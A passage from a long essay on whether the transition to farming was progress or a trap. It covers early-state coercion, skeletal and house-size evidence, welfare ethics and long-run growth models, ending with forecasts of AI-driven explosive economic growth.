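The dates are the main weakness of this case. The first states formed around 3500 BC, but the best evidence about runaways dates from at least 1,500 years later. Scott concedes that applying it to early Uruk is highly questionable. He also acknowledges that most specialists consider slavery a minor part of the Mesopotamian economy. He disagrees with them, but calls the evidence he uses scarce.

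Scott's argument about walls is even less certain, because a wall looks the same whether it was built to keep people in or out. The kings of Ur built long walls between the Tigris and the Euphrates, supposedly to keep out Amorite herders. He suspects these walls were also meant to keep farmers in, since many Amorites already lived inside them.

### Workers under the kings of Ur

The Third Dynasty of Ur ruled southern Iraq from about 2100 to 2000 BC and left nearly 100,000 texts. In *Punishment for the Coercion of Labour during the Ur III Period*, Reid (2023) used them to study how officials controlled workers. He agrees with specialists that slaves did only a limited share of the work. Most workers owed labour to the king and received benefits in return, such as rations, clothing and the use of royal land. Slaves are hard to count because the same word could mean "slave" or "servant". One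 household had about 175 people under this label, but some were managers who could write.

Even workers who were not slaves could not leave freely. A potter named Lugal-niglagare appears in one text at work, in another as a runaway in prison, and in a third back with his old crew. Another tablet lists five women whom officials sent to work for the millers because their husbands or brothers had run away. When a cattle herder died owing 142 litres of clarified butter and 180 litres of cheese, officials seized his household to settle the debt.

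The worst punishments were rare, and Reid found them used to control labour only in texts that mention slaves. One tablet records that a palace slave who had been gone for three years was to have his nose cut. Such penalties damaged valuable property, so owners had good reason to avoid them. Most runaways that officials caught went back to work under guard.

Reid's evidence weakens Scott's claim about slavery but strengthens his claim about confinement. A man whose wife must take his place if he leaves is not free, even if he has land and nobody can sell him. But the kings of Ur may have been unusually strict. In the Old Babylonian period (about 1900 to 1600 BC), workers could apparently leave most official jobs without being pursued. Control over workers could therefore loosen over time, and nobody knows how strict it was in the first states.

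### The specialists' objections

In 2019 the *Cambridge Archaeological Journal* published comments on Scott's book by ten scholars. One of them, Campbell (2019), in *Scott, Domestication and the End of History*, accuses Scott of cherry-picking. Scott relies heavily on Ur and the Qin dynasty, which Campbell considers two of the most totalitarian regimes of the ancient world. The Qin ruled China for only 15 years from 221 BC, and Campbell points out that China had complex polities for 2,000 years before the Qin. He adds that Anyang in China and Teotihuacan in Mexico had no walls. Kull (2019), in *Review of James C. Scott. 2017. Against the grain*, observes that Scott applied familiar ideas from his work on modern Southeast Asia to ancient Mesopotamia.

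Other reviewers were more favourable. Middleton (2019), reviewing *Against the Grain* for the *American Journal of Archaeology*, praised it as a counterweight to the assumption that states are a natural and desirable stage of progress. In his *Response* (2019) to the ten scholars, Scott called himself "a rank amateur".

Campbell also argues that many early states taxed people's labour rather than their crops. That weakens the theory that states needed grain, but it doesn't make states less coercive. Officials who collect labour have to make people turn up and keep them working, which takes more control than finding a farmer once a year to collect barley.

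Another objection is that early kings had to share power. The historian Thorkild Jacobsen argued in 1943 that assemblies of free men had governed the first Mesopotamian cities, and Graeber and Wengrow have revived the idea. In a Sumerian poem, Gilgamesh, the king of Uruk, asks the city's elders whether to fight a rival city. They advise against it, so he turns to the fighting men, who support him. The surviving copies of the poem date from more than 1,000 years after the first states, about as late as Scott's evidence on runaways. If the assemblies existed that early, they may have protected citizens from their king, but they would have done little for the captives in the workshops.

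States may also have protected people from violence. In *The Origins of Political Order*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama rejected the idea that life without a state was peaceful. The first farmers of northwestern Europe had no states, and they were not peaceful. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* compiles data on 2,363 skulls from six regions, and about 10 percent have healed or fatal injuries, ranging from 7 percent in France to 17 percent in Denmark. These figures probably include some accidents, but they also omit the many wounds that leave no mark on bone.

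A ruler who kept the peace could therefore have offered people something valuable, as could one who organised canals for farmers who had lost their river. But early rulers also fought wars to capture workers. Without comparable injury rates from the first states, we can't tell whether these rulers prevented more violence than they caused.

### Whether collapse freed people

Early states rarely lasted long. The Third Dynasty of Ur had five kings in about a century, which was long for the region. Scott blames epidemics, salty soil, deforestation and war, but he also thinks rulers drove their own subjects away. Carts could not profitably carry grain much further than about 48 km, so a ruler in trouble took more grain from the farmers closest to the capital. Officials knew too little about each year's harvest to judge how much they could safely take. When they took too much, farmers resisted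 or fled.

Scott argues that the collapse of a state could free these farmers from taxes, conscription and the diseases of a crowded city. After Ur fell, Amorite rulers seem to have abolished most taxes and forced labour. Central rule in Egypt broke down between about 2160 and 2030 BC, apparently without a crash in population, and taxes may have fallen there too. Scott says that most people in this era lived outside any state, and he thinks they were often freer and better fed than the subjects of states.

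The contrast in diet may be smaller than he suggests. D'Alpoim Guedes (2019) points out in *An Archaeobotanical Perspective on the Relationship between Grain Crops, Non-Grain Crops and States* that farmers in Asian states ate more than grain, since rice paddies also provided fish, ducks, insects and wild plants. People on the Tibetan plateau ate a lot of wheat and barley even in places that no state controlled.

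Collapse also brought hunger and violence. A Sumerian lament describes hunger filling Ur "like water", and Egyptian inscriptions from the period of weak rule describe plunder and looted grain stores. Scott cites an estimate that the population of the southern Levant fell to a tenth or a twentieth of its earlier level around the end of the third millennium BC. Many of these people may have been better off if most of them scattered to small camps that archaeologists have not found, but if most died, the collapse was a disaster however well the survivors lived.

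Scott accepts that life outside the state could be violent. He adds that epidemics from the cities and slave raids may have devastated people who lived far from any state. Stateless peoples may also have helped to destroy their own refuge. Middleton explains that many served as mercenaries for nearby states, which grew stronger at their neighbours' expense.

Several kinds of data could help test Scott's argument. Surveys of small settlements could show whether the countryside gained as many people as the cities lost. The strontium in tooth enamel varies with the geology of the place where a person grew up, so if flight was common, burials in the hills should include people raised near the capital. Researchers could also compare illness and injuries before, during and after a state. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* uses the right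 kind of injury data, from the skulls of 7,983 adults at 116 sites and groups of sites in the central Andes.

Even with good data, if health improved after a state collapsed, the cause might be lower taxes or simply fewer people on the same land. The best test cases are therefore places where the state collapsed but the population did not fall, as may have happened in Egypt.

*Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (Shimakura 2025) cites one such case. At Mendes in northern Egypt, between 44 and 63 percent of middle-class people had enamel defects in each of three periods, one of which was the breakdown of central rule. The breakdown therefore changed the rate by at most 19 percentage points, and we can't tell from the range alone whether the rate rose or fell.

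### Health under the early states

Shimakura's own data come from 262 people buried at two sites in the Hamrin Basin, about 130 km north-east of Baghdad. He found porous lesions of the eye socket in 78 percent of people from around 3000 BC, 65 percent from 2000 to 1500 BC and 76 percent from the time of the Assyrian empire, between 900 and 600 BC. In the Islamic period, after about AD 630, the rate was 47 percent. Enamel defects fell from 86 percent in 2000–1500 BC to 52 percent in the Islamic period. He had expected a severe drought that began around 2200 BC to make people sicker, but found no statistically significant effect.

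The samples are very small. The Islamic period accounts for 162 of the 262 people, and the rate for 3000 BC is seven out of nine. Among the periods that can be fairly compared, the differences in eye-socket lesions could be due to chance. The fall in enamel defects is clearer, but Shimakura tested the highest rate against the lowest, which makes a significant result more likely.

We also can't tell from these skeletons whether health declined when states formed. The only earlier ones, from between 5000 and 4000 BC, belonged to children of about six or younger. People in the basin probably lived mainly by herding in the third millennium BC, so we can learn little from them about how the grain farmers of the south lived. At most, we can conclude that childhood illness was common in the basin for thousands of years and may not have declined until the Islamic period.

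Skeletons from the Nile valley suggest that health varied greatly between states, and that living under a state did not always mean a sicklier childhood. Shimakura cites enamel defects in 40 percent of a group of foragers there, and in 30 to 70 percent of people in most later farming populations. The lowest rate, about 20 percent, comes from Kerma, the capital of a kingdom in what is now Sudan. One suggested reason is that people there stockpiled food they got through trade.

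### House sizes and inequality

Archaeologists can measure inequality over much longer periods by comparing house sizes within a settlement. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one household has nearly all the space. A village with houses of 30, 50, 60 and 100 square metres has a Gini coefficient of 0.23. According to *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, differences in house size in preindustrial societies are proportional to inequality of income and tend to understate inequality of wealth.

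Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared house sizes in nine regions from the 2,000 years before and after domesticated crops became common. The typical Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was between 0.2 and 0.3 in most regions. They found weak signs that inequality rose after people took up farming, especially in the Americas, but no region had a clear increase. Inequality also did not clearly rise after people began herding animals or using them to pull ploughs.

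In some regions this may be only because the samples are small, but in western Asia the estimates are precise enough to suggest that inequality within settlements changed little. Kerig and colleagues conclude that a surplus makes lasting inequality possible but not inevitable.

Data from individual regions support this. In *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, the average coefficient is 0.21 for the earlier prehistoric settlements and 0.20 for the later ones, although the data have a gap of about 1,800 years. *But some were more equal than others* finds that households at Çatalhöyük, a large farming settlement in Turkey, had broadly similar access to staple foods. Inequality there rose in the middle of the settlement's history and then fell, perhaps because residents deliberately reduced it.

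House sizes can't capture every form of inequality. A captive who slept in her owner's house would make it look like the home of a larger family. The coefficient also leaves out differences between settlements, so it would not reflect the inequality between a rich town and the poor villages it took grain from. But if early farmers had lived under a wealthy ruling class in their own villages, archaeologists should have found larger differences between houses.

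Larger differences did appear in some states. *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* found that bigger settlements had more unequal houses only in politically complex societies, and there only at major centres. In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) also found that longer-lasting settlements tended to be slightly more unequal, and that this link was stronger in complex societies.

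Inequality could grow without a state if people had nowhere else to go. Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, studied Pueblo farmers between the late AD 800s and the late 1200s. They estimated how much land suitable for rain-fed farming was unoccupied each year, and found that houses were more unequal when there was less unoccupied land. They attribute the inequality first to processes within villages, so a shortage of land was not the only cause. But the pattern would fit the idea that poorer families accepted less inequality when they could move away and start new fields.

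## What the verdict of progress or trap depends on

People can agree about the skeletons, working hours, birth rates and taxes and still disagree about whether farming was progress, because they differ on which results matter. Childe judged farming by how many people it supported, while Diamond judged it by how well they lived, and more excavation won't settle that difference.

### Average and total welfare

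Whether the switch to farming counts as progress can depend on whether a society is judged by its average or its total welfare. In a hypothetical valley, 100 foragers each have a welfare level of 10. After the switch to farming, the valley holds 1,000 people, each at a level of 6. Average welfare has fallen by 40 percent, but total welfare has risen sixfold, from 1,000 to 6,000.

Both views have awkward implications. On the average view, 10 foragers at a level of 11 are better than 100 at a level of 10, so it would be bad to add 90 people with good lives. On the total view, a million people at a level of 0.01 are ten times better than the original 100 foragers, although each life has almost nothing good in it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion.

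The total view's verdict also depends on where on the scale a life becomes just worth living. A life at that point adds nothing to the total, and a worse life subtracts from it. The example assumed that this point was 0, but it could be higher.

| Level of a life just worth living | Foragers' total | Farmers' total | Better on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 | Farming |
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 | Farming |
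| 5.8 | 420 | 200 | Foraging |
| 7 | 300 | −1,000 | Foraging |

*Totals for 100 foragers at level 10 and 1,000 farmers at level 6.*

Total welfare rises if the zero point, above which a life is worth living, is below about 5.6, and falls if it is higher. If zero is only a little above 5.6, the total falls even though every farmer has a life worth living. Average welfare falls wherever zero is set, but the percentage depends on where. With zero at 5, the average falls by 80 percent.

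Nobody knows how to set this point for people who died thousands of years ago, and child deaths make it harder. Settled Agta mothers have about one more birth than mobile ones, but more of their children die. In any society where many lives end after a few months, the total depends heavily on whether such a life counts as a gain, a loss or nothing.

Neither view depends on how welfare is distributed. The 1,000 farmers could be 900 peasants at a level of 5 and 100 landlords at 15, with the same average and total as before. Real gaps could be wide. In early seventeenth-century Geneva, life expectancy at birth was 37 years for women in the top class and 21 for women in the lowest, according to a study cited in *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* (Lahelma, 2026).

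Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, holds that things are good only for someone, and that adding up the good of different people makes no sense. Her view seems to imply that we can only ask for whom farming was good or bad. It was plainly bad for foragers who lost their land. The answer is less obvious for the farmers, because most of them would never have existed if their ancestors had kept foraging.

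### Gains that came ten thousand years later

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to chart the quality of human life over all of history in *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the overview of a 2021 essay series. His impression is that life got noticeably worse when farming began, followed no clear trend for thousands of years, and then improved quickly after the Industrial Revolution. He thinks it is now better than foragers' lives were.

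The dip in his chart comes from an adjustment he made, so it isn't evidence that farming made life worse. He mostly used income per head, but he gave the forager era a bonus equivalent to quadrupling the income of the 75 percent of people he guessed were nomadic and fairly equal. He says this was somewhat arbitrary. The chart shows his opinion, which rests on the evidence in the other essays.

His choice of scale also involves a value judgement. When he plotted quality of life against years, the forager era took up nearly the whole chart, so he instead lined up everyone who has ever lived in order of birth. *Human history in the very long run*, a newsletter article, objects that this hides how short the farming era was. That is true, but counting people makes more sense for judging welfare, because a chart by years gives a century with five million people the same weight as one with five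 billion.

Counting people also allows the verdict to change long after the transition. Suppose 40 billion people lived by farming at a welfare level of 6, and 20 billion have lived since industrialisation at a level of 15. Their average is 9, which is lower than if everyone had gone on foraging at 10. After another 20 billion people at 15, the average is 10.5. Farming would then have raised average welfare, even though the farmers' lives had not changed.

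Whether later gains can justify earlier losses is a separate question. Someone who trains for years to get a better job both makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit. A Neolithic mother who buried her children got nothing from vaccines that arrived thousands of years later, and she never agreed to suffer for later generations. One can reply that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, so a large enough gain outweighs the loss. That is a reason to be glad of the outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone would have been entitled to impose the losses.

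It is also unclear how much of the modern gain should be credited to farming. Industry could hardly have arisen among mobile foragers, since it needed cities and many people who did not produce their own food. But very little of the gain came while most people farmed. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* reports estimates that income per head grew by less than 15 percent before 500 BC, and not at all over the next 1,500 years. The share of children who died young seems to have stayed flat from about 400 BC until the modern era.

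Farming was necessary for industry, but so were fire and language. It deserves more of the credit if it made industry likely. If farming societies had only a one in ten chance of ever industrialising, someone judging the change in advance should have counted only a tenth of the benefit. We can't estimate the real chance, because industry began in Britain and spread before other farming societies could show whether they would have developed it alone. Anyone who credits farming with modern hospitals should also blame it for modern weapons and factory farms. Karnofsky leaves animals out of his chart and suspects a chart for them would look very different.

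### How good foragers' lives were

Giving the foragers a 10 may be too generous. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky averaged the figures Kelly compiled for recent foragers and found that about 20 percent of children died before their first birthday and 35 percent before age 15. Some archaeological estimates of deaths before 15 among prehistoric foragers are above 50 percent. In rich countries today, fewer than 1 percent of children die before that age.

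These deaths rule out a forager paradise, but they don't show that farming was any better. Karnofsky found similar child mortality among foragers and in later preindustrial societies, and Bocquet-Appel thinks it rose when farming began. There is no clear gain in life expectancy either. Lahelma gives a range of 20 to 40 years for both early foragers and medieval Europeans.

Violence is more contentious. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that about 15 percent of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies were violent. *Pinker's List* (2013), a chapter by one of his critics, disputes the belief that war regularly killed a large share of prehistoric people. Individual sites can't settle the question, but some contain evidence of brutal violence. Scientific American's *Prehistoric Carnage Site Is Evidence of Earliest Warfare* describes the remains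 of 27 foragers from about 10,000 years ago, found at Nataruk in Kenya. Many had died violently, some with smashed skulls or broken hands and knees.

The most useful review, *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?* (Thomson and Halstead, 2023), leaves out farming peoples, who make up much of the usual evidence, and concludes that Pinker's figure is much too high for foragers. Foragers still died violently at about 1.4 to 1.7 times the twentieth-century rate, world wars included. Some of that gap may exist because modern medicine saves people who would once have died of their wounds. Early farmers died violently at significantly higher rates than foragers, probably because they fought more wars.

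Thomson and Halstead call their own data very unreliable. Of 13,732 forager skeletons, only 154 are more than 14,000 years old, and about half of the full sample comes from California. They found usable death rates for just eight recent forager societies, and the rates vary widely. Karnofsky lists yearly rates of 42 violent deaths per 100,000 people for the !Kung and 330 for the Murngin of northern Australia. His estimates for the world today range from 7 to 35.

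Some evidence suggests that women had poor standing among foragers. Karnofsky, in *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad*, relies on a 1986 survey of 33 recent forager societies by Brian Hayden and colleagues. In 25 of them women apparently could not become leaders, and in 19 they had little or no say in band affairs. The Agta were one of the most equal peoples in the survey. Some anthropologists who lived with foragers disagree that women had poor standing. Colin Turnbull wrote that a Mbuti woman in central Africa was in no way a man's social inferior, but he also reported that the Mbuti approved of a certain amount of wife-beating and expected the wife to fight back.

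Karnofsky compares foragers with people in rich countries today, and his case is strong for that comparison. The trap reading compares foragers with early farmers, and there he sides with Diamond. He guesses that the change brought more hierarchy, slavery and violence, and that it increased the population without clearly benefiting the average person. But he marks eight of the 16 aspects of life in his table as "unknown", including mental health, friendship and how people rated their own lives. No one can say with confidence that the farmers were at 6 and the foragers at 10, rather than both near 7.

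### Whether anyone made a mistake

Diamond called farming a mistake, which implies that someone chose it and could have chosen something better. A forager who scattered seed near her camp chose to do that, but she did not choose a life of grinding grain for her descendants. In the Near East the change took about 120 generations, and no generation had to choose between foraging and farming as a whole way of life.

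The historian Ian Morris makes a similar point about a later period in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*. "Nobody is in charge," he says of how values changed in industrial Britain. People made their own decisions, and their circumstances determined which choices turned out well or badly, often in ways they could not have predicted.

The outcome of the transition to farming may have been bad, but it is hard to identify anyone who made the wrong choice. Alternatives to farming existed for a long time, but people had little reason to stop while their gardens were small, and once farmers had filled the land, no group could safely stop alone. An agreement among all the groups in a region might have left them better off, but no one could have arranged or enforced it.

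"Trap" doesn't require such a person. An animal in a pit need not have chosen badly, and nobody has to have dug the pit.

The word "trap" also doesn't specify what made people worse off. Suppose wild food was running out, and the welfare of people who kept foraging would have fallen from 10 to 5. Farmers at 6 would be in a trap, because they would be worse off than their ancestors and unable to return to the old life. But farming would still have left them better off than foraging would have. Diamond's criticism of farming depends on the stronger claim that people would have lived better without it.

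Calling farming a trap also doesn't rule out calling it progress. Someone who holds the total view can accept that most farmers lived worse than foragers and had no way out, and still think the valley with 1,000 people is better.

### Values that suit a way of life

In 1982, when Morris was excavating in the Greek village of Assiros, an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Diamond used a similar story, about a woman carrying rice in New Guinea, as evidence of what farming does to women. Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, was more interested in why the arrangement seemed natural to the old man and selfish to the students.

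In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Ian Morris argues that the way people get their energy determines which values succeed. Foragers tend to value equality and tolerate a fair amount of violence, while farmers tend to value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that run on coal, oil and gas tend to value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Pitetti (2017), in a review of the book, describes this as a kind of selection in which farming communities were more likely to survive if their values suited farming, so nearly all of them ended up with similar values.

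If Morris is right, modern readers who condemn farming for creating rank and servitude are applying the standards of their own age. He says in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that foragers thought fairness meant treating everyone the same, while farmers thought it meant recognising that people differ. Aristotle considered slavery natural. Morris says almost every society worked this way for 5,000 years, and asks whether they were all wrong.

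Morris's theory explains why a belief spreads, but a belief can spread because it helps a society grow or win wars, whether or not it is true or good for the people who hold it. Farming itself may have spread that way. Morris thinks philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are wasting their time, but that doesn't follow from the fact that people's values have changed.

It is also uncertain how many farmers accepted the values Morris attributes to them. He relies partly on texts from farming societies, but few peasants or slaves could write. Aristotle, for example, was a free man. The workers who ran away from the kings of Ur evidently disliked their position. Pitetti quotes a critic who says that Morris's own ideas suit today's ruling class. Morris dismisses the charge and denies that ideology does much to shape societies. He instead credits common sense, by which he means the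 ability to learn from experience.

His theory weakens some complaints about farming more than others. Early farmers may not have minded obeying an elder or a chief as much as a modern reader would, so it is hard to know how much welfare they lost through inequality. But hunger, infected teeth and the death of a child hurt people whatever their values.

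## Farming as an earlier jump in economic growth

Childe used population as his measure, but economists who study very long-run growth use world output, which is population multiplied by average income. Their charts show two large jumps in the growth rate, one with farming and one with industry, and some think AI could cause a third.

### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided the past two million years into three growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. He fitted these rates to 54 estimates of world output, most of them from DeLong. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains over the past 550 million years.

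| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | almost zero | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 144 times |

*Doubling times estimated by Hanson, with the growth rates and ratios they imply.*

If the next jump is as large as one of these three, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

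Hanson's forecast assumes that a faster mode is possible and would resemble the earlier ones. He allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits instead. The forecast also relies on only three ratios, one of which compares human output with the size of animal brains. Its narrow range depends on how he combined the modes. A simpler version that adds up four modes fits the data almost as well but implies a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

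He is even less confident about the timing than about the speed. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the two earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, depending on which mode is used. Another way of counting gives a date around 2070.

The 6.3-year doubling time has not held up well. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* by saying that the change to industry was still under way and the doubling time was slowly approaching six years. But output then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

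Hanson's growth rate for foragers is an average over an enormous span, and forager populations could at times grow much faster. The foragers Zahid and colleagues studied multiplied 130 times as fast as Hanson's foragers, and roughly half as fast as his farmers. Some of the apparent jump may therefore come from averaging many booms and crashes among foragers.

Hanson's equations allow each change from one economic mode to the next to be sudden or gradual. A sharp change from foraging to farming fit the data better than a gradual one. He attributes this to foraging and farming competing for the same land and labour. The change from farming to industry was smoother, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better technology.

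### Growth that feeds on itself

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that one continuous process could produce the whole growth curve, without separate growth modes. A larger population has more ideas. Anyone can use an idea without taking it away from anyone else, so a good one can raise everybody's output. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who then had more ideas, so growth sped up as the population rose.

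David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied this reasoning to world output since 10,000 BC. The core of his model is the equation

*g* = *sy*^*B*

*y* is output, *g* is its growth rate, *s* is a constant and *B* is how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, the growth rate never changes. Kremer estimated *B* at 1 for population, which means doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Roodman estimated it at about 0.55 for output.

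Whenever *B* is above 0, output reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose *B* is 1 and the economy takes 1,000 years to double. Its growth rate doubles over the same period, so the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. The infinite series of doublings, 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, takes 2,000 years in total. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the last, and the total is about 3,150 years. In general, the time left until output reaches infinity is 1/(*Bg*), where *g* is the current growth rate.

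In Roodman's fitted model, economic output reaches infinity in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Using the average growth rate since 2000 gives a date some 20 years later, because the economy has recently grown more slowly than the long-run curve implies. He takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable and that the equation stops applying at some point, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources that production depletes, output in the model shot up and then collapsed.

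An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected world population and announced, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was random variation around a smooth curve. He added random shocks to the model, fitted it to the data up to each date and simulated output at the next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at all four dates since 1990. A smooth curve misses the acceleration of the nineteenth century, which is evidence for separate jumps.

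Kremer's best evidence for the continuous account comes from five regions that were isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. A perfect match among five regions would happen by chance one time in 120. But Tom Davidson points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might explain part of the ranking.

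### Machines that do research

In Davidson's account, the feedback between people and ideas broke down around 1880, when families in industrial countries began having fewer children as they got richer. Extra output then raised incomes rather than population. Since about 1900, income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year.

AI could restore the feedback between output and labour that existed when extra grain fed extra farmers. If machines could do all the work that people do, including research, a growing economy could build more of them, and they would produce more ideas.

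Davidson calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. He notes that growth has risen above its previous range before. It first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of over one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. He also considered stagnation quite plausible, since ideas are getting harder to find and slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

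*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly compares efficiency gains in AI to population growth. If someone finds a way to run an AI model on half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. In the paper's model, making each researcher more capable can't sustain the acceleration if the number of researchers stays fixed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms has to speed up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 percent. This is the condition that *B* is above 0 in Roodman's equation. By their calculations, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent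 more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

The measurements behind such estimates are crude. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's reported figure of about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Another report found that engineers were merging roughly eight times as many lines of code a day by mid-2026 as in 2024. Lines of code don't measure discoveries, and people may misjudge their own productivity, but all of these measures have been rising.

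Full automation could have a much larger effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that returns to research in three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. Once AI does all the research, any value above 1 means that progress accelerates. If returns stayed that high and nothing else ran short, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. This is compatible with the 9 percent estimate because that estimate describes a period when people were still doing much of the work.

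### Growth forecasts and bottlenecks

Most economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect on the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions for the United States. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters. The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical official and private forecasts.

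Karger and colleagues also described a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent. Disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than of how soon it would exist.

One reason for such modest forecasts is the idea of weak links. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI eliminates 90 of them. The project still takes ten days, so research becomes ten times faster, but making the AI better at the same tasks adds nothing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

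Jones and Tonetti (2026) built this into a model of the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they estimate that automation produced about half of past growth, mainly by transferring tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their projections that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

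The result depends heavily on how soon the remaining tasks are automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent on the view that automation will come earlier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but they limit growth permanently only if some essential task can never be automated or people insist on having a human do it.

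The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth are highly sensitive to the returns to accumulating machines. If those returns are even slightly too low, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. This is a fair reason to distrust anyone who is certain of the outcome, but Davidson observes that forecasts of steady growth have the same problem, since in most models they require a parameter to have exactly the right value.

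### How reliable the ancient figures are

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the evidence for the curve. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological data and found very little support for continuous acceleration. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this may have been a single transition. He suspects that Kremer exaggerated the role of new ideas, because farming economies also grew by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals.

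In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for accelerating growth can depend on the population estimate for AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual estimate for AD 1 is too low, and the population only doubled in the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable without any acceleration.

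Christiano accepts that the early figures are poor, but he doesn't think poor data favours separate jumps. Three modes require more adjustable numbers than one smooth curve, and he argues that the better data since 1500 fit continuous acceleration. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel replies that foraging, farming and industrial economies worked so differently that different growth rates would be unsurprising. He adds that the exchange of crops with the Americas boosted the population after 1500, which may have been a fluke.

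Roodman objects in the same discussion that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* is 1, when any value above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel's estimate from population data up to 1700 ranges from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with no acceleration or with nearly as much as Roodman found.

Garfinkel's objection rules out treating explosive growth as the continuation of a known trend, but it is a weaker argument against the idea that growth could jump again. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky points out that if modern growth was a new mode rather than part of a smooth acceleration, another mode might follow. Whether AI will cause one depends on what machines can do and which bottlenecks remain, so better population figures for 5000 BC wouldn't resolve the question.

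### More people or richer people

Output can grow because there are more people or because each person has more. For small changes,

growth in output = growth in population + growth in income per head
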